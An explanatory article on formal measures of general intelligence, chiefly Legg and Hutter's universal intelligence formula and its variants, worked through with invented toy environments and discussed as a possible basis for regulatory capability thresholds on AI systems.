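# Formal measures of general intelligence and their use in capability thresholds

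## What is a formal measure of general intelligence, and what is a capability threshold?

A formal measure of general intelligence is a mathematical rule that scores any system that acts, whether a chess program, a language model, an animal or a person, on its general ability rather than its skill in one task. Computer scientists have proposed such measures since the late 1990s, mostly to understand what intelligence is. In regulation, a capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which some duty, safeguard or pause takes effect. If stricter duties are to begin once an AI system becomes capable enough in general, and not merely good at one dangerous thing, regulators and rival companies need to know which measure to use to tell when that has happened.

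A threshold has three parts: an indicator, which is the quantity measured; a cut-off, which is the value that triggers the rule; and a consequence, which is what must happen then. In a drink-driving law, these are the alcohol in a driver's blood, the legal maximum, and the loss of the licence. Proposals for AI often leave some parts open. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 2026, proposes perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts text) as an indicator, alongside other evaluations. The proposed consequence is that developers must show adequate safeguards before they go further, but the statement gives no cut-off. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a "first limit" eight days earlier, but according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* he set neither the limit nor a date. Replying for the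 rival developer Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that this kind of score is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

### Agents, environments and value

Intelligence tests made for people do not carry over easily to machines. An IQ score places a person relative to a population. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that machines form no stable population, because some may outperform others by orders of magnitude and the distribution shifts whenever the technology improves. They wanted an absolute scale, so they distilled ten existing definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, into one of their own: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

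To turn this into mathematics, they used the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent is anything that chooses an action given everything it has observed so far. The environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The framework doesn't specify how the agent works internally, so the agent could be a program or a human pushing buttons. In the formulas, the agent is the rule (or policy) that gives each action a probability after each possible history.

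Legg and Hutter's example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. The environment is everything that tosses the coins and pays the player. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. Always guessing 1 is therefore the best strategy, and it requires no learning. But if each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, guessing 2 earns more on average. An agent that keeps count of the results will switch to guessing 2 and then earn more on average than an agent that always guesses 1.

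The goal is not a separate part of the model, because the environment determines what earns reward. A coin-guessing game that rewarded wrong guesses would be a different environment, even with the same coins. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) conceded that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and gives out rewards. They included this system in the environment for convenience. They kept it out of the agent because an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum and ignore everything else.

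Using rewards also makes it possible to test agents that don't understand language. For example, we can't explain a task to a cat, but we can feed it when it does the task. However, a low score is ambiguous, because the agent may have been unable to solve the task or may never have worked out what the task was.

An agent's performance in one environment still has to be reduced to a single number, which is difficult because rewards arrive over time. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with an agent that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up only at round 640. Which is better depends on how much later rewards count. The usual solution is to multiply each reward by a fixed factor below 1 for every round of delay, but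 someone has to choose the factor. With a factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead.

Legg and Hutter wanted one definition without an adjustable setting, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of an agent π in an environment μ is then the total reward it can expect there:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in successive rounds, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

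The Two Coins Game breaks this condition if the prize is a dollar a round forever. It meets the condition if the prize starts at 50 cents and halves each round, and with fair coins the rule "always guess 1" then has a value of ½. But halving the prize also means that each environment, rather than the formula, sets how much early rewards count relative to later ones. After ten rounds, less than a tenth of a cent remains to be won, so an agent that needs ten rounds to detect a bias gains almost nothing by detecting it.

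### Simplicity, counted in bits

One environment tests only one kind of skill, so a general measure has to combine an agent's values over many environments. Legg and Hutter use every environment whose workings a computer could calculate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many of these, and infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to a finite total, so some environments must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, for a reason they take from ordinary intelligence tests.

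A typical test question is which number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, because the numbers go up by two. Yet the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58, so the data don't rule out 58. People prefer 10, and examiners mark it correct, because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. If using Occam's razor well is part of intelligence, a measure of intelligence should reward it, and it will on average if simpler environments are given more weight.

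A more intelligent agent will not always do better than a less intelligent one. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points in turn to twenty $10 notes on a table and gives the player each note for which the player says "yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes again, and the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter call this dumb luck, and they want a measure that credits the action most likely to succeed given what the agent knows.

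Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple an object is by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a very short program can print 0 a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

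The same measure applies to environments, because a program can describe each of them, but it does not reflect how hard they are. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment in which the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does. The program for that environment is long, but an agent that does nothing performs perfectly in it.

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. The definition therefore specifies a reference machine, a universal computer that is in effect the programming language used to measure length in bits. Changing the machine adds at most the length of an interpreter, the program that lets the new machine run the old one's code. The interpreter's length is the same for every object, and Legg and Hutter expect it to be small for reasonable machines.

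A reference machine can have a lot of knowledge built in. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, the AI researcher Hernández-Orallo (2026) presents a test that uses a language model as the machine. Prompts take the place of programs, and a prompt counts as more bits the less probable it is under the model. The phrase "the kings and queens of England" is then a short program for the list of monarchs, because the model already contains the list. A minimal machine with no knowledge of history would need a program that spells out the names.

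### Definitions and tests

No general method computes Kolmogorov complexity exactly. A search can find shorter and shorter programs, but in general it cannot establish that none shorter exists. Legg and Hutter accept this because they offer a definition of intelligence, not a test that someone can carry out.

They defend the separation with an analogy to randomness. In theory, an infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can look for every possible regularity, so in practice people check for many, and a sequence that passes only seems random. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those checks, anyone could have built a patterned sequence that passed them, and it would have been random by definition.

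Alan Turing's imitation game tests for intelligence without defining it. A machine passes if human judges, exchanging typed messages with it, cannot tell it from a person. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, observe that Turing avoided a definition deliberately, and that his test therefore reveals almost nothing about what intelligence is. They also worry that a program made of special routines for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies could earn a respectable score on an IQ test but be nearly useless at anything else.

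A law or an agreement between companies has to refer to a test that someone can run. Without a definition of the ability being tested, however, no one could argue that a system lacks the ability despite passing the test, or has it despite failing.

### Order and distance

Even scores from a test that everybody trusts may carry less information than they appear to. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) recommends, as one basis for the field, an account in which measuring means mapping a relation among things, such as "is at least as capable as", onto a relation among numbers. If the mapping preserves only order, the scale is ordinal, and replacing the scores 1, 2, 3 with 1, 10, 500 loses nothing. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal gaps represent equal differences, and only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. A ratio scale also has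 a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

Measures of ability use different types of scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) grades the demands of tasks from 0 to 5 and describes those grades as ordinal. It treats IQ as an interval scale and argues that AI evaluation should aim for ratio scales. Hernández-Orallo claims a ratio scale for his test, on which each additional bit of difficulty doubles the computation that a search for the answer may take. Equal improvements in text prediction scores may not reflect equal gains in intelligence. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, expects smaller improvements in the score to accompany larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the unknown limit of how predictable text is.

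A fixed threshold only requires a measure that can rank systems, because a system has either reached the threshold or it hasn't. A rule that limits how far AI may exceed human ability, or how much it may improve in a year, requires a measure on which the size of the difference between two scores is meaningful.

Distances between scores also matter within the measure, since a general score usually adds up or averages results from separate tasks. Suppose two systems are graded from 0 to 5 on two tasks. The first gets 0 and 5, an average of 2.5, and the second gets 3 and 3, an average of 3. Squaring every grade preserves the order on each task, but the averages become 12.5 and 9, so the first system now leads. Legg and Hutter's framework stipulates the spacing, so that a reward of 0.4 counts exactly twice as much as a reward of 0.2 in every environment.

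### Four families of measure

Researchers have built general measures in four main ways. Some statistically fit a single scale to results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for AI models), as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Others score a model by its average error on one very broad task, predicting unseen text, as in OpenAI's proposal to use log-perplexity. The AI researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns, meaning how much new skill it gains relative to its built-in knowledge and experience. Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves goals by adding up its expected total reward over all computable environments, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit of its Kolmogorov complexity.

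## How does the Legg–Hutter formula rank agents?

The formula follows Legg and Hutter's informal definition phrase by phrase. An agent's "ability to achieve goals" becomes its value V(π, μ), the total reward that the agent π can expect in the environment μ. The "wide range of environments" becomes every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. To get a single number, Legg and Hutter multiply each value by a weight that depends on K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and add up the results:

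Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all such environments μ

Legg and Hutter call Υ(π) the universal intelligence of agent π. An environment whose shortest program has 3 bits gets a weight of 1/8, while one that needs 20 bits gets a weight of about one in a million.

The sum covers only computable environments because many others have no finite description. Nobody could simulate those, and most would contain little structure for an agent to learn. The restriction still allows chance, since a short program can assign equal probability to heads and tails without predicting any particular toss. Some critics object that the physical universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that standard physics, including quantum theory, contains no law known to be uncomputable in this sense. Even if such a law existed, they argue, an agent that could handle a wide range of computable environments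 would most likely still function well.

The weight halves with each extra bit because a bit has two possible states. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular 3-bit program is 1/8, and each further bit halves that chance. On the reference machines that Legg and Hutter use, no program is the beginning of a longer one, so a run of tosses can produce at most one program and the chances of all programs add up to no more than 1. Bill Hibbard notes in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) that this keeps every agent's score between 0 and 1.

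The score is therefore roughly the reward an agent should expect if coin tosses picked its environment and it wasn't told which one it was in. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*. Under mild technical conditions, any measure that takes a weighted average over environments equals, up to a constant factor, performance in a single environment. That environment behaves like one of the others, chosen at random at the start.

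Legg and Hutter weight each environment according to its complexity rather than its difficulty, which they take to be the complexity of its simplest good solution. They want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which means preferring simpler hypotheses about their surroundings. Each hypothesis is a model of the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect reward, so the weights have to depend on the length of the shortest model of the environment.

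### From random moves to planning ahead

Legg and Hutter applied the formula to a series of agents. Leaving aside agents that try to do badly, the least intelligent is one that chooses every action at random. It still scores well in environments that reward any action, but it can't exploit even the simplest regularity.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a very high value in the chess environment. But that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue only plays chess, so its universal intelligence is very low. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

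Legg and Hutter rank a very basic learning program above both a random agent and Deep Blue. The program keeps a table of observations and actions, with statistics on the rewards that followed. When an observation recurs, it takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action 10% of the time. Legg and Hutter argue that almost every environment has some structure that this program would exploit and a random agent would not. They rank it above Deep Blue because Deep Blue would miss trivial regularities in some of the most basic environments.

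The table learner, too, misses some patterns. In one game, an agent can play "up" or "down" and receives a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate, but an agent can discover this only by relating its current action to the last one, and the table learner keeps no record of that. A learner whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards will find the pattern.

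In a game with a playground slide, an agent needs more than memory to do well. In round k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. An agent that starts round k at the top slides down whatever it does and receives 2^(−k). Resting forever earns 1/16 in total, while repeatedly climbing and sliding earns 1/3. Both table learners usually rest, because they consider only the next reward. Legg and Hutter therefore add an agent that estimates the next two rewards and maximises their sum, and they rank it higher still.

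Legg and Hutter argue for this order but do not prove it. The crucial steps rest on phrases such as "immediately clear" and "in general", and they never compare Deep Blue with the random agent. They rank the learner with two-step memory above the table learner because its larger table can adapt to every regularity that the smaller one can. This does not settle the ranking, because a larger table takes longer to fill and rewards may run out in the meantime. In the alternation game the reward halves every round, so half of the total reward depends on the first opportunity to alternate, before any agent has evidence. An agent that acts at random for the first five opportunities and then alternates perfectly can expect only about 52% of the available reward, compared with 50% for a random agent.

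Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually hard to establish in theory which of two more complex agents scores higher, and they don't calculate an exact score for any agent. Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, write that the infinite sum "seems inherently intractable at first glance". They derive exact scores only for agents that would behave the same way if rewards and penalties were swapped, and only on reference machines built for the purpose.

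### An invented class of five environments

The five environments below and their lengths in bits are invented to make the arithmetic easier to follow. "Free reward" rewards the agent whatever it does. "Up pays" and "down pays" each reward one action, and "alternating pays" rewards a change of action. In chess, the agent gets a reward of 1 for winning.

The rewards in the four simple games are spread evenly over so many rounds that an agent loses a negligible amount while learning. A learner that has found the rule then earns 0.95, because it takes the right action 90% of the time and moves at random the other 10%, when it is right half the time. An agent that can't learn to alternate is assumed to earn 0.5. The chess master plays perfect chess and answers "up" in all the other games.

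| Environment | Bits | Weight | Random agent | Table learner | Two-step memory | Chess master |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reward | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Up pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Down pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Alternating pays | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Chess | 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.391** | **0.503** | **0.517** | **0.375001** |

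The table learner's sum, for example, is ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × 0.95 + ⅛ × 0.95 + 1/32 × 0.5, or about 0.503. An agent with a value of 1 in every environment would score 0.531, the sum of the weights.

The Legg–Hutter formula gives an agent 0.014 points for remembering one more step, almost 15,000 times as much as for playing perfect chess, which earns less than a millionth of a point. Legg and Hutter intended the formula to rank a general but modest learner above a brilliant specialist.

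The chess master even ranks below the random agent, but this depends on which games are in the class. If a sixth game, also of 5 bits, rewarded agents for repeating their last action, the chess master would get the full score in it and the random agent would get half. The chess master would then lead by about a millionth. Almost all of the chess master's score comes from always answering "up", which takes no intelligence.

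A small drop in performance could also reverse the order of the two learners. The learner with two-step memory would rank below the simpler one if its larger table slowed it enough to reduce its value in both "up pays" and "down pays" from 0.95 to below 0.894. Hibbard makes a related argument about the full measure: a finite number of environments always determines nearly all of an agent's score, so a less intelligent agent that makes lucky early choices in simple environments can gain a lead that a more intelligent agent cannot make up in difficult ones.

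Combining agents can raise a score, but only if the combined agent uses each skill where it applies. Alexander and colleagues proved that an agent which randomly picks one of several others to imitate from the start scores the weighted average of their scores. An agent that picked the table learner or the chess master with equal probability would score 0.439. An agent that recognised a chessboard, played like the master there and used the table everywhere else would score 0.503126.

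### AIXI and humans

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined before he and Legg proposed their measure. AIXI starts by treating the formula's weights as the probabilities of being in each environment. After every observation, it updates these probabilities, considers all possible future interactions, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

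An agent built on the same principle for the five invented environments would recognize chess immediately from the board. In the other four, it would start with no reason to prefer either action, and might try "up". If this earns a reward, the game is "free reward" or "up pays", and "up" will always be correct. If it earns nothing, the game is "down pays" or "alternating pays", since the first move in "alternating pays" cannot earn a reward. The weights of 1/8 and 1/32 make "down pays" four times as likely.

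In round 2 the agent plays "down", which is right in both games. In round 3 the two games reward different actions, and the agent follows the more likely hypothesis and plays "down" again. If no reward comes, it knows the game is "alternating pays" and makes no further mistakes. It has lost one reward in either game, so over a thousand rounds it would still score 0.531 to three decimal places.

AIXI has to do this for all computable environments. No computer can run it, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and even if it were computable, calculating all possible futures would be infeasible. But unlike the order of the simple agents, some of AIXI's properties have been proved. Legg and Hutter cite a theorem that AIXI converges to optimal performance in every environment where a general agent can do so. These environments include prediction and classification problems.

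AIXI ranks first by design. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's rank is not independent evidence that the formula measures intelligence. The theorems matter because they describe what an agent at the top of the scale could do.

Legg and Hutter are unsure how humans would rank. They think a person should be able to spot and exploit the structure of an extremely simple environment. They find it hard to say how well people would do in more complex ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. They suggest that humans may not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, and that only experiments could tell.

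### Do simple environments deserve more weight?

Equal weights are possible if the number of environments is finite, but they can make a ranking meaningless. In a game of three rounds where either "up" or "down" wins each round, there are eight possible schedules of winners. An agent that always plays "up" makes 12 correct choices out of 24 across the eight schedules. So does an agent that starts with "up" and then repeats the last winner, because the winner changes as often as it stays the same. Every possible agent averages 12, because under equal weights past winners don't help predict the next one.

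Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a "no free lunch" theorem for a version of Legg and Hutter's measure with finite environments. His 2009 version of the proof assumes that an environment never returns to an earlier state and that all environments with the same number of states have equal weight. Under these assumptions, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

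Some critics have taken the theorem to mean that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that it doesn't apply to their measure because they don't use equal weights. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) reach a similar conclusion about optimisation, the search for the input that gives a function its best value. They argue against treating all functions as equally probable and suggest weights under which some search methods outperform others. But the need for unequal weights does not by itself justify favouring simple environments.

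Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because intelligent agents use Occam's razor. Their game with the banknotes and the gun shows how the weights reward this. If the deadly game counted as much as a harmless version in which "yes" always pays, the sensible player who keeps saying "yes" would have no advantage under the measure. But a program for "yes always pays" is shorter than one that adds an exception in round 13. If the exception took ten more bits, the deadly game would have 1/1,024 of the weight of the harmless one, and the sensible player would score much higher on average. The same holds for any environment that follows a pattern and later breaks it, provided that the break lengthens the program.

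The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They consider "simplicity" too vague because people interpret it very differently, and they know of no "serious foundation" for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be true. They say scientists find simplicity and complexity side by side, with elementary particles making up galaxies and organic molecules making up mammals. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) makes the same objection to using the razor in science generally.

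Dominitz and Manski accept that simplicity matters in machine learning, but for practical reasons such as the amount of computation needed and how well predictions carry over to new data. Neither reason requires the true hypothesis to be simple. They also question why anyone should have to pick one hypothesis when they could report what follows from each plausible one.

The complaint about vagueness is weak against Legg and Hutter, because their definition of simplicity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine, although that choice can change the ranking. The complaint about probability is stronger, because they describe their weights as probabilities assigned in advance but give no evidence that short programs are more likely to describe the real world. They could claim instead that the weights only express what people mean by intelligence, as the marking of IQ tests suggests.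 But then a high score would not by itself be a reason to expect success in the real world.

Decision theory, the framework that Dominitz and Manski prefer, helps to show which parts of a ranking depend on the weights. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. There is no uniquely correct way to choose among options that nothing dominates. In the invented class, the learner with two-step memory dominates the table learner, which dominates the random agent, so any positive weights would rank those three in the same order. But neither the chess master nor the learner with two-step memory dominates the other, and the chess master would rank higher if the weight of chess rose above about one seventh.

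Even the three simple agents no longer rank in the same order in every environment once the full set is included. For instance, one environment gives no further reward to any agent that repeats an action it was just rewarded for, and a learner will usually do worse than a random agent there. Only the formula's weights can keep such environments from having much effect on the ranking.

Predictors that use the same kind of weights as Legg and Hutter are reliable in every computable environment, but this offers less support for Occam's razor than it may appear to. *Solomonoff induction (2026)* attributes the reliability to universal dominance rather than simplicity. A dominant predictor gives any sequence of observations at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any rival in a very broad class gives it. This reliability follows however one writes the weights down, and the paper finds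 it unclear what Occam's razor adds.

An agent that uses weights to make predictions can start with poor ones and correct them as evidence comes in. The agent in the invented class thought "down pays" four times as likely as "alternating pays", but needed only one mistake to correct itself. Legg and Hutter's formula uses the weights to score agents, and no evidence changes them, so "alternating pays" counts for 1/32 even if it is the only game an agent will ever play.

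Hibbard raises an objection of another kind. When an agent looks for a program that explains what it has seen, the program is an answer, and Occam's razor recommends short answers. In the measure, by contrast, the programs are questions. Longer ones pose more difficult questions, so he thinks that they arguably deserve more weight, not less. (He included this point, he notes, although the paper's reviewers had discouraged it.)

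A measure could follow this suggestion and give more weight to longer programs up to a limit of, say, 1,000 bits, but not indefinitely. If infinitely many weights have a finite sum, only finitely many can be larger than any given size, such as one in a million, so every environment beyond some length must have a tiny weight. The remaining dispute is over which environments should count most before the weights fall away, and how fast they should fall.

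### Weights for the world at hand

Environments full of language, tools and other people probably need long programs, so they count for very little under Legg and Hutter's weights. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted a measure closer to the intelligence of humans and practical AI systems, which combine some generality with specialisation to particular environments and goals. He called it pragmatic general intelligence. Goertzel (2021) restates the formula in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*. In slightly simplified notation it is:

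Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T), summed over environments μ, goals g and periods T

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, which whoever applies the measure can choose freely. Goals are separate from environments, so one environment can contain several, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in environment μ. τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge progress towards the goal over a period of the given length, and 0 otherwise. V is the agent's expected reward while pursuing the goal during that period.

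This approach can reverse the ranking on the invented class. Suppose the world at hand is a chess club, and ν gives chess a weight of 0.9 and each of the other four games 0.025. If every game has one goal and one natural period, the chess master scores 0.95 and the learner with two-step memory scores 0.096.

Goertzel measures breadth separately, as the entropy of an agent's success across contexts. This "intellectual breadth" is high when success is spread evenly and low when a few contexts account for most of it. With the chess club's weights, and ignoring the computing resources each agent uses, the learner's breadth is 2.0 bits and the chess master's is 0.35 bits. Separate scores for capability and breadth can show that a system is highly capable in the world where it operates but very narrow, whereas its universal intelligence score would only be low.

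Another of Goertzel's variants, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides success by the computing resources used to achieve it. Legg and Hutter oppose building efficiency into the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain is smaller. For the same reason, they would give full credit to an impossibly large table of precomputed answers if it worked well in a wide range of environments. Goertzel's efficient version would give the table a lower score because of its size.

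Choosing weights for a particular world partly answers Dominitz and Manski, because people can check against experience whether the weights match the situations an agent will face. But two evaluators with different worlds in mind can choose different weights and rank the same agents in opposite orders. A score also goes out of date when the agent's circumstances change. Legg and Hutter avoided these problems by fixing one set of weights for every agent, but under those weights, skill at chess hardly affects the score.

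## What score does a thermostat get?

A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. It learns nothing, but it counts as an agent, so it has a universal intelligence score. A fixed rule like this is a trivial controller, the simplest of which repeat one action forever.

Every agent scores above zero on Legg and Hutter's measure, even one built to fail. Rewards are never negative, so no environment can lower an agent's total, and at least one environment gives its full reward whatever the agent does. Such an environment can have a large weight, because its program doesn't need to process the agent's actions and can be very short. Other short programs reward one particular action, and if an agent always repeats the same action, some environment rewards it.

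In the invented class of five environments, an agent that always plays "up" earns the full reward in "free reward" and "up pays", and nothing in the other three. Without observing anything, it scores 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, which is 71% of the maximum of 0.531.

In a single environment, an agent that ignores everything can even match the best player. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proved this for agents and environments that don't involve chance. In the proof, the agent simply replays a list of the actions the best player took. Against a chess program that always answers the same moves in the same way, a list copied from one won game wins every time. Alexander concludes that no single environment of this kind can measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter's sum covers many environments, and a list that wins one game is useless in most others, but the sum gives the most weight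 to games in which repeating one action is enough.

### A room with a heater

Suppose we add a sixth environment, "room", to the class. Its program is 6 bits long, so its weight is 1/64. In each round the agent sees a reading of "cold" or "warm", each half the time and in no particular order. "Up" switches the heater on and "down" switches it off. The agent earns that round's share of the reward if it switches the heater on when the room is cold or off when the room is warm.

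The thermostat does this perfectly and has a value of 1. A constant action is right half the time, and so is a random one. In the other five games there is no temperature to read, so assume that the thermostat treats a missing reading as "cold" and always plays "up". (If it always played "down" there, its score would be the same.)

The constant agent now scores 0.383, the thermostat 0.391 and the random agent 0.398. The random agent outscores the thermostat, even though the thermostat controls the room perfectly, because random actions earn half the reward in "alternating pays", where a constant action earns nothing.

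Most of the thermostat's score of 0.391 has nothing to do with temperature. It gets 0.25 from "free reward" and 0.125 from "up pays", which happens to reward the action it keeps repeating. The room adds 0.016, but choosing actions by coin flip would have earned half of that. Only about 0.008, or 2% of the score, comes from controlling the heater better than chance.

### A high floor, and hard tasks that hardly count

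There are two separate objections to these numbers. One is that the floor is too high, since an agent with no ability gets most of the available score. The other is that hard tasks such as chess hardly count. A measure could have either fault without the other. For example, it could give every trivial controller zero and still give chess no weight, or it could give chess most of the weight and still give every agent a quarter of a point regardless of ability.

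Alexander quantifies the complaint about hard tasks by claiming that almost all environments have a Kolmogorov complexity above 100 bits, but that an agent's score depends almost completely on the rest. The first half follows from counting, because there are only finitely many programs of up to 100 bits and infinitely many longer ones. Alexander asserts the second half without proof, and it is less secure. A single environment of 101 bits has a minute weight, but the number of environments can almost double with each extra bit, which nearly offsets the halving of the weights. As Hibbard argued, some cut-off must exist, but it need not be as low as 100 bits.

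Environments within Alexander's limit can be complicated enough to baffle people. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) offers some evidence from a test that uses randomly generated programs as environments. Legg and Veness generated 200,000 usable programs in a language whose instructions are single symbols, about ten in all. Almost 40% of the programs had 10 symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Programs of fewer than 5 symbols did not produce very interesting environments, while by 30 symbols many of the environments looked incomprehensible to the two researchers. A 30-symbol program in this language carries about 100 bits, which is within Alexander's limit.

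This weakens the complaint as a claim about complexity in general, but any particular hard task still gets very little weight. Long programs together carry noticeable weight only because there are so many of them, and hardly any of them resemble chess or bookkeeping. If a task's shortest program has 100 bits, perfect skill at that task alone adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the score.

### Moving the zero

The simplest way to deal with the high floor is to subtract the random agent's score from every other agent's. The thermostat then gets about −0.008 and the constant agent −0.016. The table learner, which can learn the right response to each reading and so earns 0.95 in the room, gets +0.120.

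Subtracting the chance score makes the ratios between agents' scores more informative. The learner with two-step memory scores only 3% more than the table learner on the original scale, but 12% more after subtraction. Subtraction cannot change the order of any two agents or give chess more weight. Adding just one game, the 5-bit game that rewards repeating the last action, would also raise the thermostat's score from negative to +0.008.

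In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe change the environments instead. To get a reliable score from a small sample, they require environments to be discriminative, which rules out "free reward", and balanced in the score an agent can expect. Removing only "free reward" lowers the thermostat's score from 71% of the maximum to 47%, compared with 50% for the random agent and 90% for the table learner.

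Balancing the rewards removes the rest of the score that an agent can get by acting at random. In Legg and Veness's test, the first bit of each program determines whether the sign of every reward is reversed. A random agent gains as much in the normal version as it loses in the reversed one, so it should score zero, and it did in their experiments.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows rewards from −1 to 1 and pairs each environment with a twin in which every reward has the opposite sign. It shows how to give each environment and its twin the same complexity by modifying a reference machine so that every program must begin with one of two keywords, one for normal rewards and one for reversed rewards. On such a machine, any agent that ignores rewards scores exactly zero, because its rewards in each environment cancel those in the twin.

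The thermostat is such an agent if it reads only the temperature. It earns 1 in the room and −1 in the reversed room, where heating a cold room brings a penalty. The table learner earns 0.95 in "up pays", and in the reversed version it learns to avoid "up" and loses only 0.05. The extra keyword halves all the weights, and the table learner ends up with +0.120, the same as under subtraction.

An agent's twin treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards. Alexander and Hutter argue that an agent and its twin should have opposite scores, since one seeks out what the other avoids. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for any weighted sum over environments, this is equivalent to the seemingly weaker demand of giving zero to every agent that would act the same if rewards and punishments were swapped. Under the second demand, an agent that imitates either a given agent or its twin, with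 equal probability, must score zero because the swap doesn't affect it. Its score is the average of theirs, so their scores must be equal and opposite.

An agent that reliably seeks punishment therefore gets a negative score. Alexander and Hutter compare it to someone who answers every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which is as hard as answering every question right. One could ignore the minus sign and call such an agent intelligent. They treat both the signed and unsigned scores as valid, and the thermostat gets zero on both. The signed score measures performance, while the unsigned score measures the ability to push rewards to either extreme.

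Symmetric rewards also give some more capable systems a score of zero. The invented chess master plays to win whatever the rewards are, so it loses in the reversed game exactly what it gains in the normal one. A language model that carried out written instructions superbly but ignored rewards would also score zero. The correction removes the floor by counting only what an agent does in response to rewards, which excludes a great deal of useful skill.

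### Weighting by difficulty

None of these changes to the zero gives hard tasks more weight. A more direct approach is to weight each environment by what Legg and Hutter call its difficulty, defined here as the length of the shortest policy that does well in it. The room is easy by this standard because a policy as short as a thermostat's does well in it.

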